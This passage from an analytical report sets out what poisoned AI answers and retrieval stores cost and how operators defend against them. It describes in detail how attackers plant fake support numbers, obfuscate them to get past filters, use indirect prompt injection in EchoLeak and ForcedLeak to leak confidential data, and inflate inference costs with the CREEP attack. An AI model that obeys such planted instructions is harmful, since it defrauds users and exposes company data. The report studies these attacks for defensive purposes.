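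The 98% figure is the highest of more than 20 results for the most susceptible of five models. CloudTweaks (2026), in an interview with one of Lasso's researchers, counts 17 techniques plus five combinations, while Underhill counts 24 techniques. The two most susceptible models are more than a year old. An operator whose assistant runs on a more resistant model would greatly overstate its risk by using 98% as the adoption rate.

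### Recommendations for sale

Lasso tested techniques similar to those that marketing agencies sell openly. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier research which found that authoritative wording, quotations, citations and statistics affect whether a page appears in AI answers. The statistics a business adds to its pages can be real or invented. BGR's *You Can Easily Trick AI Chatbots Like ChatGPT And Gemini* describes GEO as a growing marketing industry, and 404 Media's *How Brands Use Reddit to Poison AI Search* reports that marketing companies manipulate Reddit to get their clients into AI search results.

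The clearest evidence on prices comes from China. On 15 March 2026, the state broadcaster CCTV's annual consumer-rights programme exposed companies that sell places in AI recommendations. City News Service's *Faked Data Fools AI* (2026) reports that these companies promised to make clients' products rank prominently in AI answers, so that advertising would look authoritative. Basic packages cost 299 yuan (about $40), and a one-year contract promising a place in the top three cost up to 6,600 yuan (about $900).

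To test the claims, an industry insider bought a GEO program for 39.9 yuan, or about $5, and made up a smart wristband with absurd features such as "quantum entanglement sensing." The program wrote more than ten articles, including expert reviews and customer testimonials. Within hours, mainstream Chinese assistants were recommending the wristband.

A seller's promise of a top-three place doesn't prove that the method works, and clients may overestimate what they are buying. But at these prices, an attempt can make sense even if a business expects to gain little. In Hu's model, a single attack on an honest rival is profitable when half the success rate exceeds the cost as a share of the market's value. If the market is worth $100,000 a year, the $900 contract costs 0.9% of it, so the attack is profitable at any success rate above 1.8%. With the $5 program, the threshold is 0.01%.

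### Fake customer-service numbers

Fraudsters can profit more directly from false answers. In September 2026, researchers at Vigilance Security described a campaign they named Dark Sourcery. NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские эксперты* (2026) reports that the attackers publish many posts, PDF files, reviews and fake support pages, each giving a false phone number, email address or link for a well-known company. ChatGPT, Gemini and AI Overviews sometimes present these as the company's real contact details. The targets include airlines such as Delta and Lufthansa, travel platforms such as Airbnb, and banks such as Chase and Wells Fargo.

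Someone who asks an assistant how to change a flight may reach a fake call centre. Its staff offer to make the change, then ask for card details or charge far more than the airline would. The caller already expects to pay for something, so false answers of this kind are likely to lead to losses more often than, say, false facts about films.

According to Globes' *Israeli experts uncover AI scam as tech giants deny liability*, the attackers also publish thousands of new posts every day on government and university sites and on social media. Some posts contain phone numbers written with emojis and special characters, which get past filters but which AI systems can still read. Deletion is normally an effective remedy for poisoning, but it is less reliable here because copies in web archives can continue to supply the false number.

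None of the reports gives the attackers' costs. If each post cost €0.05, the same as a fake social media comment, 3,000 posts would cost €150 a day. The call centre is probably more expensive because it needs trained staff and a way to take payments.

Vigilance's system found attacks on 374 brands. ilSoftware.it's *Dark Sourcery colpisce 374 aziende manipolando le risposte dei chatbot* notes that this is the security company's own count, not an independent census. Because it counts targeted brands, it corresponds most closely to W in the loss chain. No rate is given for how often an assistant gives out one of the false numbers.

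The harm is real, but the number of victims is unknown. Kurir's *Pitate ChatGPT za pomoć, a on vas može poslati prevarantima* reports that the researchers called some of the phone numbers and reached people who offered help with bookings or bank accounts, and that the conversation could turn to card details. ilSoftware.it relays reports that people had payment information stolen after calling numbers that AI systems had given them.

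Other investigations make it unlikely that Vigilance misread a few odd answers. Gizmodo reports that the security company Aurascape had earlier found scammers' phone numbers in answers from Perplexity and AI Overviews. It adds that con artists have planted such numbers in ordinary Google results for years. Security Boulevard's *AI Overviews Rife With Scam Phone Numbers* (2026) relays similar findings from Wired.

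Nobody has clearly taken responsibility for fixing the problem. The researchers told Globes that most of the impersonated companies they contacted declined to act because nobody had broken into their systems. Google replied that its bug bounty programme does not cover misleading AI answers. OpenAI closed the report because its model's answers vary between queries, so the results were not reproducible.

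OpenAI's reason is a weak justification for ignoring the problem. Suppose an assistant gives a false number in 5% of its answers to a certain question. Someone who asked the question ten times would have about a 60% chance (0.95¹⁰) of never seeing the false number. Yet if people asked it a million times a year, about 50,000 answers would contain the false number. A company can test for this kind of error only by asking the question many times and estimating how often the false number appears.

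### How often chatbots repeat the Pravda network

Political campaigns are harder to assess because their harm is difficult to observe. The most disputed case is the Pravda network, a group of websites that republish pro-Russian material in many languages. The French government agency VIGINUM exposed more than 190 of its sites in February 2024, according to *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), which describes how developers kept the network's pages out of a model's training data. The network published over 3.6 million articles that year. It copies its content from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). The American Sunlight Project, a research group, has argued that the network aims to influence chatbots and not human readers, a tactic known as "LLM grooming."

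The network's budget is unknown. Even if a model had written every article, at 700 tokens each and $10 per million tokens, the writing would have cost about $25,000 for the year, not counting staff and hosting.

In March 2025, NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, asked ten leading chatbots about 15 false stories that the pro-Russian Pravda network had spread (Techdirt, *Automated ‘Pravda’ Propaganda Network Retooled To Embed Pro-Russian Narratives*). The chatbots repeated the false stories 33% of the time, and seven of them cited Pravda articles as sources (Nukta, *Russian disinformation 'infects' AI chatbots, researchers warn*). These citations suggest that the seven chatbots retrieved the pages when answering, though the network may also have affected their training data.

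Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) found much lower rates in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*. From Manchester and Bern, they asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok 13 questions about Kremlin-linked claims. Only 5% of the answers repeated disinformation, and 8% referred to Kremlin-linked websites (UTS, 2025). The researchers, quoted by Pulse-Z, say most of those references were included to debunk the content. Fewer than 4% of all answers can therefore have used a Pravda site as a source without debunking it.

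Much of the gap may come from the choice of questions. NewsGuard asked only about false stories that it knew the network had spread, so it tested chatbots where the network was most likely to influence their answers. Alyukov and colleagues asked a wider mix of questions. They found that references to Pravda were concentrated in answers to questions that mainstream outlets had covered poorly, and they argue that data voids explain the results better than grooming does. However, their study used only 13 questions, which can't represent everything people ask about the war in Ukraine.

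Results may also depend on when a system is tested. One of NewsGuard's questions, whether President Zelensky had banned the social network Truth Social, produced no references to Pravda sites, according to the appendix *References to Pravda domains by prompt type*. When the writer of the UTS article tried the same story, ChatGPT and Copilot called it false and linked to fact-checkers. Developers may have improved their systems, or fact-checkers may have filled the void, as news coverage did for Germain's championship.

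The two explanations are also compatible. In *Talking points* (2025), an investigation into chatbots that surface Russian state media, Maristany de las Casas notes that hostile states may be targeting data voids deliberately. According to Lawfare, propagandists can do this by repeating a story and its distinctive terms across many fringe sites, so that a search for those terms finds little else.

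An organisation estimating its exposure could use a rate of 33% for questions that repeat the wording of a planted story and 5% for ordinary questions on the same subject. If one question in 20 repeats the wording, the combined rate is 6.4%.

### Leaks from company assistants

The cases so far involve the open web, but researchers have also used indirect prompt injection, through planted documents, to extract data from closed company systems. In June 2025, Aim Labs, part of the security company Aim Security, disclosed a flaw it called EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that searches a company's emails and files.

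The attacker sends an email to an employee, who does not have to open it. When the employee later asks Copilot about a related subject, the retriever may select the email along with confidential documents. Instructions in the email then make the model put confidential text into the web address of an image. The employee's browser requests the image automatically, which sends the text to the attacker. Aim's researchers suggested writing a long email that covers many subjects, so that more questions would retrieve it. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers and said it knew of no affected customers.

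Noma Security disclosed a similar flaw, ForcedLeak, in September 2025. It affected Agentforce, Salesforce's system for running AI agents over customer records. Many companies that use Salesforce have a public web form for sales enquiries. Noma's researchers put instructions in the form's description field. When an employee asked the agent to handle the enquiry, it followed the instructions and sent out customers' contact details. Salesforce allowed agents to connect only to approved domains, but one of these had expired, and Noma bought it for about $5. Salesforce took back the domain and tightened its checks before the disclosure.

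Both cases were demonstrations, and neither company reported a theft, but they lower the estimated cost of access. The calculation for a closed store assumed a $5,000 bribe, whereas any outsider can add text for free to a store that takes in emails or web forms. The main expense was the expert work of finding the flaw. The vendor's repair then protected every customer at once, which makes such work a risky investment for a criminal. No single repair can protect against fake phone numbers on thousands of websites.

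### Unreported failures and interested reporters

People are more likely to write about tests that work than tests that fail. Suppose 50 marketers each try to plant a false claim and five succeed. If all five publish their results but only one in 20 of the others does, the published success rate will be about 70%, when the true rate is 10%. Burke's test is more useful than most because she also reported the 13 queries and two assistants on which it failed.

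Published cases probably overstate the success rate per attempt and understate the number of attempts, because attacks can stay hidden. A business that has paid to appear in AI recommendations has no reason to announce it, and a customer who pays an inflated fee may never learn that the phone number came from a planted page.

Many of those reporting these cases have a commercial interest in them. Lasso, Vigilance, Aurascape, Aim and Noma sell security products. Makosiewicz works for Ahrefs, which sells search-marketing software, and NewsGuard licenses its ratings to technology companies. This doesn't make their findings false, and Microsoft and Salesforce strongly corroborated the reported flaws in their products by repairing them. No comparable evidence confirms Vigilance's count of 374 brands, although other investigators have found the same kind of fraud.

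| Case | Attacker's outlay | Change in the answers | Confirmed harm | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hot-dog ranking, 2026 | 20 minutes | ChatGPT, Gemini and AI Overviews repeated it; Claude did not | None; demonstration | Germain (BBC), via Newser |
| Invented deodorant, 2026 | $11.25 and about an hour | ChatGPT ranked it first in 4 of 4 narrow answers; absent from 13 general ones | None; demonstration | Burke, via *Experiment on the AI recommendation shelf* |
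| Colloidal silver claim, 2026 | Not stated | Promoted in up to 98% of runs; two of five models resisted | None; controlled test | Lasso, via Underhill |
| Invented wristband, 2026 | About $5 for software | Chinese assistants recommended it within hours | None from the test | CCTV; City News Service covers the exposé |
| Dark Sourcery, 2026 | Unknown | False support contacts for some of 374 targeted brands; rate unknown | Fraudulent call centres confirmed; victims uncounted | Vigilance, via Globes and Kurir |
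| Pravda network, 2025 studies | Unknown; 3.6 million articles in 2024 | False claims in 33% or 5% of answers, depending on the study | Not measured | NewsGuard, via Nukta; Alyukov and colleagues |
| EchoLeak, 2025 | One email, plus expert work | Copilot could send out confidential text | None known; repaired | Aim Labs |
| ForcedLeak, 2025 | One web form and a $5 domain, plus expert work | Agentforce sent out customer contact details | None known; repaired | Noma Security |

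## Evidence on what a manipulated answer costs its victims

Tests and investigations of deployed systems show that planted text changes answers, but they record almost no financial losses. Official fraud statistics help little because they classify cases by type of crime, not by where the victim found the false phone number. Estimates of L, the average loss per act, therefore rely mostly on similar failures with other causes: support scams, a chatbot error that no attacker caused, and ordinary data breaches. The exception is the cost of extra computing, which researchers have measured in the laboratory.

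### Who bears the loss

Suppose an AI search engine gives out a scammer's phone number as an airline's, and a caller loses money. The airline may lose a customer and has to deal with the complaint. The company that runs the search engine loses very little unless users leave or a court makes it pay. But if a company's internal payments assistant gives an employee a false account number, the company that runs the assistant is also the victim.

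| Who loses | What they may lose | When the operator pays |
|---|---|---|
| The user who acts on the answer | Money, health, time | If it is liable or chooses to compensate |
| The operator | Computing, investigations, leaked data, customers | Always |
| The misdescribed firm or person | Sales, reputation, time spent on complaints | If they win a claim against it |
| The public | Trust in accurate answers, informed votes | Practically never |

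An operator that considers only its own profit will compare the price of prevention with its own share of the loss. The earlier Gordon–Loeb example had an expected annual loss of $30,000 and a control whose first $1,000 halves the risk. If the operator bears a share f of the loss, its best spend in dollars is

1,000 × (√(30f) − 1)

or zero if the result is negative.

| Operator's share of the loss | Its best spend | Remaining expected loss | Part that falls on others |
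|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $4,480 | $5,480 | $0 |
| 50% | $2,870 | $7,750 | $3,870 |
| 20% | $1,450 | $12,250 | $9,800 |
| 3% | $0 | $30,000 | $29,100 |

An operator with a 20% share saves about $3,000 on protection, but the total expected loss rises by almost $6,800. An operator with a share below one-thirtieth spends nothing. Both have correctly calculated what is best for themselves, but they spend too little from society's point of view. The same incentive may explain why most of the companies impersonated in the Dark Sourcery campaign declined to act.

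### Fraud reported to the FBI

IC3 (2026), the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center, received 47,794 complaints about technical-support and customer-support fraud in 2025. Victims lost $2.1 billion, according to IC3, or about $44,000 per complaint. Its other categories include several frauds that a poisoned answer could lead to:

| Type of fraud | Complaints | Reported loss | Average per complaint | Similar poisoned answer |
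|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical or customer support | 47,794 | $2.1 billion | $44,000 | A false support number |
| Business email compromise | 24,768 | $3 billion | $121,000 | A false supplier account number |
| Credit card or cheque | 18,774 | $282 million | $15,000 | A fake site that collects card details |
| Non-payment or non-delivery | 56,478 | $503 million | $8,900 | A recommended shop that never delivers |

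In business email compromise, a fraudster uses a hacked or imitated email account to persuade a company to send money to the wrong place. The result is the same as in the supplier example, and the average loss is more than twice the $50,000 payment assumed there.

None of these totals measures manipulation of AI sources. Support scammers also reach people through cold calls and fake on-screen warnings. If AI answers had supplied the scammer's phone number in 1% of the support cases, they would account for about 480 complaints and $21 million, but the actual percentage is unknown.

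The FBI's new figures on AI don't measure the cost of a manipulated answer either. HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025* reports 22,364 complaints involving AI, with losses of nearly $893 million. The techniques it lists are voice clones, false identity documents, fake social profiles and convincing videos. Criminals used these to deceive people directly, rather than by poisoning an AI system that people trust.

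The averages also can't be used directly in the loss formula. They cover only people who complained to the FBI, and someone who lost $40 is less likely to complain than someone who lost $40,000. L is also an average over everyone who acted on the answer, including people who lost nothing. If one caller in 20 lost the average $44,000 and the rest hung up before losing anything, L would be $2,200.

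### Whether people check the answer

Evidence on H, the share of false answers that somebody acts on, is poor. Digiday's *WTF is AI poisoning?*, an explainer for marketers, cites a finding that only 8% of people double-check facts in AI search answers. It does not name the study, so it is unclear whether the researchers watched people or asked them about their habits. If they asked, the true share of people who double-check may be lower, because people tend to overstate how careful they are.

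Even a reliable figure for how many readers check answers would not be enough to calculate H, because most people who read an answer without checking it don't act on it. Suppose 5% of readers would act on a false answer if nobody checked. If 8% of them check, and every check reveals the error, H falls only to 4.6%. If half of them check, it falls to 2.5%. Some checks will also fail because the attacker has planted pages that support the false answer, as Lasso did with its fake publications.

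An operator can get a better estimate from its own users by counting how often they open the cited sources and asking a sample of them a week later what they did with the answer. It should do this separately for each type of question, because people probably check more carefully when more is at stake.

### Moffatt v. Air Canada

In one well-documented case, Jake Moffatt made some effort to check an airline's policy and was still misled. After Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. It replied that customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but Air Canada did not accept applications after travel.

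The chatbot's reply linked to the page with the correct rule. Moffatt also spoke to an employee by phone that day about the size of the discount, but there is no evidence that the employee said anything about applying afterwards. Moffatt could therefore have found the correct rule by following the link, and probably by asking the employee, but still bought two full-price tickets for about C$1,630.

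In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case, British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal ordered the airline to pay C$812.02: C$650.88 in damages, C$36.14 in interest and C$125 in tribunal fees. The damages were the difference between what Moffatt paid and what the reduced fares would have cost with taxes and charges.

The legal ground was negligent misrepresentation, so Moffatt had to show that Air Canada owed him a duty of care, that its statement was inaccurate and negligent, and that he suffered a loss by reasonably relying on it. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and held that a company is responsible for everything on its website, whether on a static page or in a chatbot's reply. It also saw no reason why customers should have to check one part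 of the site against another.

Nothing in the ruling suggests that anyone had manipulated the chatbot's sources. Air Canada gave no information about how the chatbot worked, so it may not have retrieved documents. The C$812 shows what a similar wrong answer could cost in a small consumer dispute.

The tribunal did not have to consider poisoning, where an operator could argue that it had taken reasonable care and an outsider had deceived it. That argument would presumably depend on what the operator had done to control who could write to the source. Another company might also rely on its terms and conditions. Air Canada tried to, but failed to produce the relevant part of its contract.

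The award gave Moffatt full compensation, but it took 15 months and a formal claim. Few people will go to that trouble over a few hundred dollars. Suppose a chatbot misleads 1,000 customers, who lose C$650 each, and 20 of them win awards of C$812. The operator pays C$16,240 on a total loss of C$650,000, or 2.5%. In the Gordon–Loeb example, a share that small would justify no spending on protection. Legal fees, staff time and bad publicity would increase the operator's share, and in this case the publicity may well have cost Air Canada more than the award.

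### IBM's survey of data breaches

The most widely quoted figures on leaks of confidential data come from an annual survey sponsored by IBM and conducted by the Ponemon Institute, a research company. IBM (2026) puts the average cost of a breach at a record $4.99 million, based on 602 organisations that suffered breaches between March 2025 and February 2026. According to *Policy without control*, Emerging Europe's review of the results, Ponemon conducted 3,558 interviews in 16 countries and regions.

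IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* gives an average loss of $5.89 million for prompt injection, the category closest to EchoLeak and ForcedLeak. That is 18% above the average for all breaches. The report does not separate instructions hidden in retrieved documents from those an attacker types into a chatbot. Because the survey covers breaches, it also does not show what a company loses when an assistant gives a wrong answer without a breach.

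The prompt-injection average also comes from few cases. About 21% of the organisations, or 126, reported an incident involving an AI model or application. The two most common types were misconfigured cloud services and compromised connected software, at 27% each. If those percentages refer to the 126 organisations, each type affected about 34 of them. Prompt injection was no more common, so its average would come from about 34 organisations at most.

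IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* (2025), the previous edition, states that Ponemon's sampling was not scientific, so nobody can calculate a margin of error. It adds that the sample probably over-represents organisations with mature security programmes, and that the researchers extrapolated costs instead of taking them from accounts. They did not test whether organisations that declined to take part had different costs. Emerging Europe reports the same limits for the 2026 edition and notes that IBM sells the kinds of product that the findings favour.

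The survey covered only organisations that had already had a breach, so it does not show how likely a breach is. It found that 21% of them had an AI incident, but an expected annual loss has to be calculated from the probability that an organisation like the reader's will have such an incident in a year. Multiplying 21% by $5.89 million and budgeting for an expected annual loss of $1.24 million would therefore be a mistake.

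The prompt-injection average of $5.89 million is also unsuitable for a small leak. Emerging Europe gives a cost of $192 for each customer record containing personal details. At that rate, a planted web form that extracted 500 customers' records would cost the organisation $96,000, about one-sixtieth of the average. Neither figure is reliable for such a small leak, because some costs, such as an investigation, hardly depend on the number of records. But an organisation that budgets for $5.89 million whenever an assistant can read customer data will usually overestimate its loss.

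Still, the survey shows that operators bear much more of the cost of leaks than of wrong answers, so they have a stronger financial reason to prevent data leaks than false phone numbers. Detection, escalation and lost business made up 63% of breach costs, which all fall on the organisation itself. More than half of the organisations hit through an AI system reported direct financial loss, according to Help Net Security's *Data breach cost 2026 averaged $4.99 million, AI attacks ran higher* (2026).

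### The cost of longer answers

*Inference Cost Attacks for Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models* describes an attack in which planted documents make the model's output longer, which raises the operator's costs. The attacker tries to keep the answer correct so that users have little reason to complain.

The attack software, CREEP, submits the target question and records the answer, the retrieved documents and the number of output tokens. A small language model then writes a new document on the subject. In the version that raised costs most, the document contradicts the facts behind the correct answer, so the answering model uses extra tokens to work out which account is right. CREEP adds the document to the store and submits the question again. It scores the document on whether the system retrieved it, whether the answer remained correct and looked normal, and how much the output grew.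 It then uses these scores to train the writing model.

The researchers tested the trained attack on 100 questions from Natural Questions, with five retrieved documents per question. The last column of the table shows the operator's estimated extra cost for 10,000 targeted questions, assuming a normal output of 300 tokens, including any hidden reasoning, and a price of $10 per million output tokens.

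| Answering model | Document retrieved | Retrieved, and answer still correct | Average output compared with normal | Extra bill for 10,000 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85% | 64% | 13.12 times | $364 |
| Qwen-turbo | 92% | 77% | 2.52 times | $46 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 91% | 58% | 2.22 times | $37 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 86% | 44% | 1.90 times | $27 |

The averages include questions for which the system did not retrieve the document. If a share r of questions retrieve it and their outputs grow m times, the average is

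r × m + (1 − r)

GPT-5's outputs grew about 15-fold when the document was present. The paper attributes the large increase to GPT-5 usually giving short answers but reasoning at length about the contradiction. The relative increase would tend to be smaller for a system that already reasons at length.

The abstract reports the 13.12 figure alongside a success rate of over 90% and no harm to the answers, but those results come from different settings. With GPT-5, the system retrieved the document for 85% of the questions, and for about a quarter of those the answer was no longer correct. A language model judge found signs of manipulation in three-quarters of the outputs. A less conspicuous version of the attack increased GPT-5's token use by a factor of 7.55 but hardly affected Claude Sonnet 4.

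At the assumed price, the 13-fold increase adds 3.6 cents per question. If it affected all of a company's million questions a year, the annual bill would rise from $3,000 to about $39,400. But CREEP writes each document for a particular question, so an attacker would need a great many documents to affect them all. If 1% of the questions were affected, the company would pay an extra $364 a year, probably less than the cost of investigating.

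The attacker gains nothing directly from this. Posting a document alone costs the attacker $3.33, and the operator loses that much only after about 90 affected questions. The attack therefore makes most sense for a rival or an extortionist, and against a public service that answers the same question many thousands of times a day.

Ordinary poisoning can also lengthen answers unintentionally. When the researchers used PoisonedRAG's texts against Qwen-turbo, output rose 1.5 to 1.7 times on average.

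### Misdescribed businesses and the public

A business can lose sales because of answers from an AI system it does not run. Digiday reports that marketers worry about rivals planting bad reviews or false claims for AI systems to repeat. It gives no figures for actual losses, and its interviewees disagree about the danger. The head of one research company says competitors can't push a brand down ChatGPT's rankings but can ruin its reputation. The head of a marketing agency doubts they can easily do either to an established brand, because AI models draw on many sources.

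The experimental evidence partly supports both of them. Established brands kept their place in Burke's general queries, but SIREN's edited pages often moved a chosen business to first place, which pushes down every business that had ranked above it.

A company misdescribed in an AI answer may find that a denial on its own website is not enough to correct the record. Digiday cites a survey of 1,000 consumers in which only 29% said they would believe a brand over an AI answer that contradicted it. The survey comes from Skyword, a content-marketing agency that benefits if brands worry about this, and people may not act as they say they would in a survey.

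A company targeted by false claims can estimate its loss by counting the sales it would lose. Suppose people ask AI systems about its product 10,000 times a year, 10% of the answers contain a false claim, and 5% of the people who read the claim were going to buy the product. If none of them do, the company loses 50 sales a year, or $10,000 at a profit of $200 each. The company that runs the AI system bears none of this loss.

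Part of this $10,000 may go to a rival as extra profit, which is a transfer rather than a loss to the economy as a whole. The net loss is what customers lose by ending up with worse products, plus what businesses spend on manipulation and counter-manipulation. Digiday reports that some brands already post in forum threads to correct false claims about themselves.

The public's loss is the hardest to estimate in money. The studies of the Pravda network counted false answers but did not measure whether anyone changed their mind or their vote. Nobody has put a reliable figure on the damage when people stop trusting accurate answers, which Hu's model represents by assuming that the market shrinks. A regulator needs to include such losses in its assessment, although an operator can reasonably leave them out of its budget.

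### Liability and insurance

Liability rules can correct some of the underspending by moving losses from users to operators. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, expressly treats software as a product. Injured people must prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not negligence. A third party's contribution to the damage, such as exploiting a security weakness, does not reduce the manufacturer's liability. An operator that sells a poisoned system therefore could not escape liability by blaming the attacker, provided that its failure to keep the poisoned document out counts as a defect.

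However, the directive lets individuals claim for death, injury, property damage and the destruction of private data, but not for purely financial loss. A traveller who pays a fake call centre or a passenger in Moffatt's position would therefore get nothing under it. Companies can't claim at all. The directive's preamble also states that information is not a product, so lawyers may dispute whether a false answer is defective software or just bad information. The strongest claims would probably come from people whose health suffered, such as a coeliac patient who took colloidal silver on an assistant's advice.

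Insurance can then move the operator's share to an insurer. Its value depends largely on rare, very expensive incidents, which also dominate the average loss. Suppose that 99% of incidents cost $100, 0.9% cost $10,000 and 0.1% cost $1 million. The average is

0.99 × $100 + 0.009 × $10,000 + 0.001 × $1,000,000 = $1,189

The typical incident costs $100, but 84% of the average comes from one incident in a thousand.

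An organisation with records of 100 such incidents has a 90% chance of having none of the largest kind in them. The average in its records would then be about $190, less than a sixth of the true figure. If the records included one, the average would be more than $10,000. An average based on 34 or fewer breached organisations has the same problem, and a small number of huge losses may also account for much of the FBI's $44,000 figure.

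With a policy that pays everything above the first $10,000 of each incident, the operator bears an average loss of $199 per incident, plus the premium. If the policy excludes claims involving AI, the operator bears the full $1,189, six times as much. An exclusion can therefore make a large difference even if it affects only one incident in a thousand. Even without such an exclusion, a policy against computer intrusion may not cover a payment that an employee made willingly after an assistant gave them a false account number.

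## What defences stop, what they cost to run and what they break

Technical defences can prevent losses, whereas insurance and liability rules only move them from one party to another. Most published defences act after the retriever has chosen its passages. Some lower the exposure rate by removing suspicious passages before the model reads them. Others lower the adoption rate by limiting how far any one passage can influence the answer. Their developers usually report that they stop most attacks with little downside. Two evaluations from October 2026 cast doubt on many of these results, because a small change in the planted text or the scoring rule can make the same defence look much better or worse.

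### Filtering out suspicious passages

One of the simplest filters measures perplexity, which is how badly a language model predicts a text. Strings of odd characters have high perplexity, so a filter can catch them by blocking any passage that scores above nearly all harmless ones. But passages written by a language model are as fluent as ordinary text. In *Ranking Is Not Deciding* (Kumar and Sahaym, 2026), a perplexity filter missed every text from PoisonedRAG. A similar filter failed against the forum text in the WARP tests.

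Other filters look for passages that resemble one another. An attacker who plants five texts for one question usually has one model write all five to support the same false answer. *Rescuing the Unpoisoned* (Kim, Lee and Koo, 2025) compared the embeddings of passages from the MS-MARCO question set. On a scale where 1 means identical, the average similarity was 0.976 among planted passages and 0.309 among harmless ones.

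The defence in *TrustRAG* (Zhou, Lee and colleagues, 2025) uses this similarity in the first of its two stages. The software splits the retrieved passages into two groups and removes a group whose members are suspiciously alike. It also compares the passages' wording to avoid discarding a good passage grouped with a single planted one. In the second stage, the software has the language model write down what it learned in training about the question, compare this with the remaining passages, discard the ones that conflict and answer from the more reliable source.

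A single planted passage has no near-copies for the first stage to detect, so the defence depends mostly on the second stage. Zhou and colleagues tested this case on HotpotQA with Mistral-Nemo, an open model. PoisonedRAG succeeded 68% of the time with no defence, 54% with the first stage alone and 13% with both. The test questions concern public knowledge, which a model has often learned in training. The second stage would probably help much less in a company store, because the model has not learned facts such as a supplier's account number. The model may also reject a true update because its training is out of date, which is the problem retrieval is meant to solve.

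Kim and colleagues designed RAGDefender to remove planted passages without a language model. For questions that a single passage can answer, it splits the passages into two groups and finds the five most distinctive words in the whole set. If most passages contain more than half of those words, it treats the larger group as planted; otherwise, it treats the smaller group as planted. The size of that group determines how many passages it removes, starting with those that appear most often among the most similar pairs. With 20 planted passages and five harmless ones per question, it removed 94% of the planted ones. The attack's success rate against Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro fell from 89% to 2%.

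Each of the two groups contains at least one passage, so RAGDefender's estimate for these questions is never zero. The software always removes at least one passage, even if nobody has planted any, so a system that retrieves five loses at least a fifth of them. According to Kim and colleagues, this rarely matters, because the passage with the correct answer survived 97% of the time and accuracy without an attack fell by at most 2%. The loss could be larger for an assistant that has to summarise everything it retrieves.

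A fourth kind of filter checks every pair of passages for contradictions and keeps the largest set that agrees. This protects a system only if harmless passages outnumber the planted ones. In Kumar and Sahaym's test, the attacker planted five texts per question and the system retrieved ten passages. The filter missed 93.5% of the planted texts and blocked 45.8% of the harmless passages, probably because the planted texts all agreed with one another.

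### Answering from one passage at a time

RobustRAG gives the model each passage separately, collects an answer from each and combines the answers, without trying to identify which passages were planted. In one version, the software keeps the keywords that appear in enough of the separate answers, and the model writes the final answer from those keywords. A planted passage, however persuasive, can change only the separate answer drawn from it.

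This makes a mathematical guarantee possible. Suppose the system simply takes a vote among the separate answers, and an attacker replaces m of the passages. At worst, each replacement takes one vote from the correct answer and gives it to a wrong one. The correct answer is therefore certain to win if

votes for the correct answer − votes for the leading wrong answer > 2m

If eight of ten passages support the correct answer and two support a wrong one, the correct answer leads by six votes, so replacing any two passages cannot change the result. RobustRAG combines its answers differently but provides the same kind of certificate. For a given question and maximum number of planted passages, it guarantees a minimum accuracy whatever those passages contain. The guarantee therefore holds even against attackers who know exactly how the defence works. None of the filters described here provides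 that guarantee.

RobustRAG's guarantee holds only if the number of planted passages stays within the assumed maximum. When Kim and colleagues planted four passages for every harmless one, PoisonedRAG succeeded 84% of the time against RobustRAG with GPT-4o. The guarantee is also weak when few passages contain the answer, as is common for Natural Questions. If two passages support the correct answer and no others support any answer, replacing one of the two with a passage that supports a wrong answer produces a tie.

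Reading passages separately also makes answers worse when there is no attack. The figures below are from Zhou and colleagues' tests of RobustRAG's keyword version with Mistral-Nemo and one planted passage per question. The last column shows the share of questions an attacker would have to target for RobustRAG to improve overall accuracy.

| Question set | Accuracy without an attack, undefended and defended | Accuracy under attack, undefended and defended | Break-even share |
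|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 78%, 54% | 28%, 51% | 51% |
| Natural Questions | 69%, 57% | 42%, 54% | 50% |
| MS-MARCO | 82%, 72% | 52%, 72% | 33% |

The loss is largest on HotpotQA, probably because its questions require facts from two passages, which the model never processes together. Hardly any operator has a third of its questions under attack, but RobustRAG could still be worthwhile at a much lower share if the attacker's answers do far more harm than ordinary mistakes, as they might in a payments assistant.

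### Measuring how much each passage influenced the answer

A language model gives every part of its input a numerical weight, called attention, each time it writes a word. Choudhary, Palumbo and colleagues (2026), in *Through the Stealth Lens*, use these weights to look for planted passages. They argue that if one passage in ten overrides the other nine, it must have had an unusually large influence on the answer. Their filter averages the weights across the model's layers, adds up the weights on the most heavily weighted words in each passage and calculates each passage's share of the total. It then removes passages with an abnormally high share. They report accuracy up to about 20% higher than with other defences.

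Choudhary and colleagues state the conditions under which they expect this to work:

- Fewer than half of the retrieved passages are planted.
- The honest passages agree, and at least two of them support the correct answer.
- The defender can read the attention weights.
- The attacker wants the model to give a particular answer.

The second condition matters because a legitimate passage would also attract most of the attention if it were the only one containing the answer, and the filter might remove it. This is most likely on obscure subjects, which are also the easiest to poison. Kumar and Sahaym note that the filter's published false-positive rates range from 5% to 45%.

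An operator that uses a closed model such as GPT-4 can't read its weights, so it has to run a second, open model whose weights it can read. The filter also can't measure what influenced an answer until the model has generated one, so if the filter removes a passage, the model has to answer the question again.

### Proof of a document's origin

An operator can also check where a document came from. When a document enters the store, software can record who submitted it and attach a digital signature, a code that stops matching if anyone alters the text. The system can then refuse unsigned documents or give them less weight. In the supplier example, it might accept account numbers only from contracts that the finance department had digitally signed. An outsider's email or web form would lack that signature, so this check would also have made attacks like EchoLeak and ForcedLeak harder.

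A signature shows who submitted a document but doesn't show whether the document is true. A dishonest employee can sign a false invoice, and so can a thief with an employee's password. Someone who buys an expired domain can get valid credentials for it. Few pages on the open web carry a signature that a search system could check.

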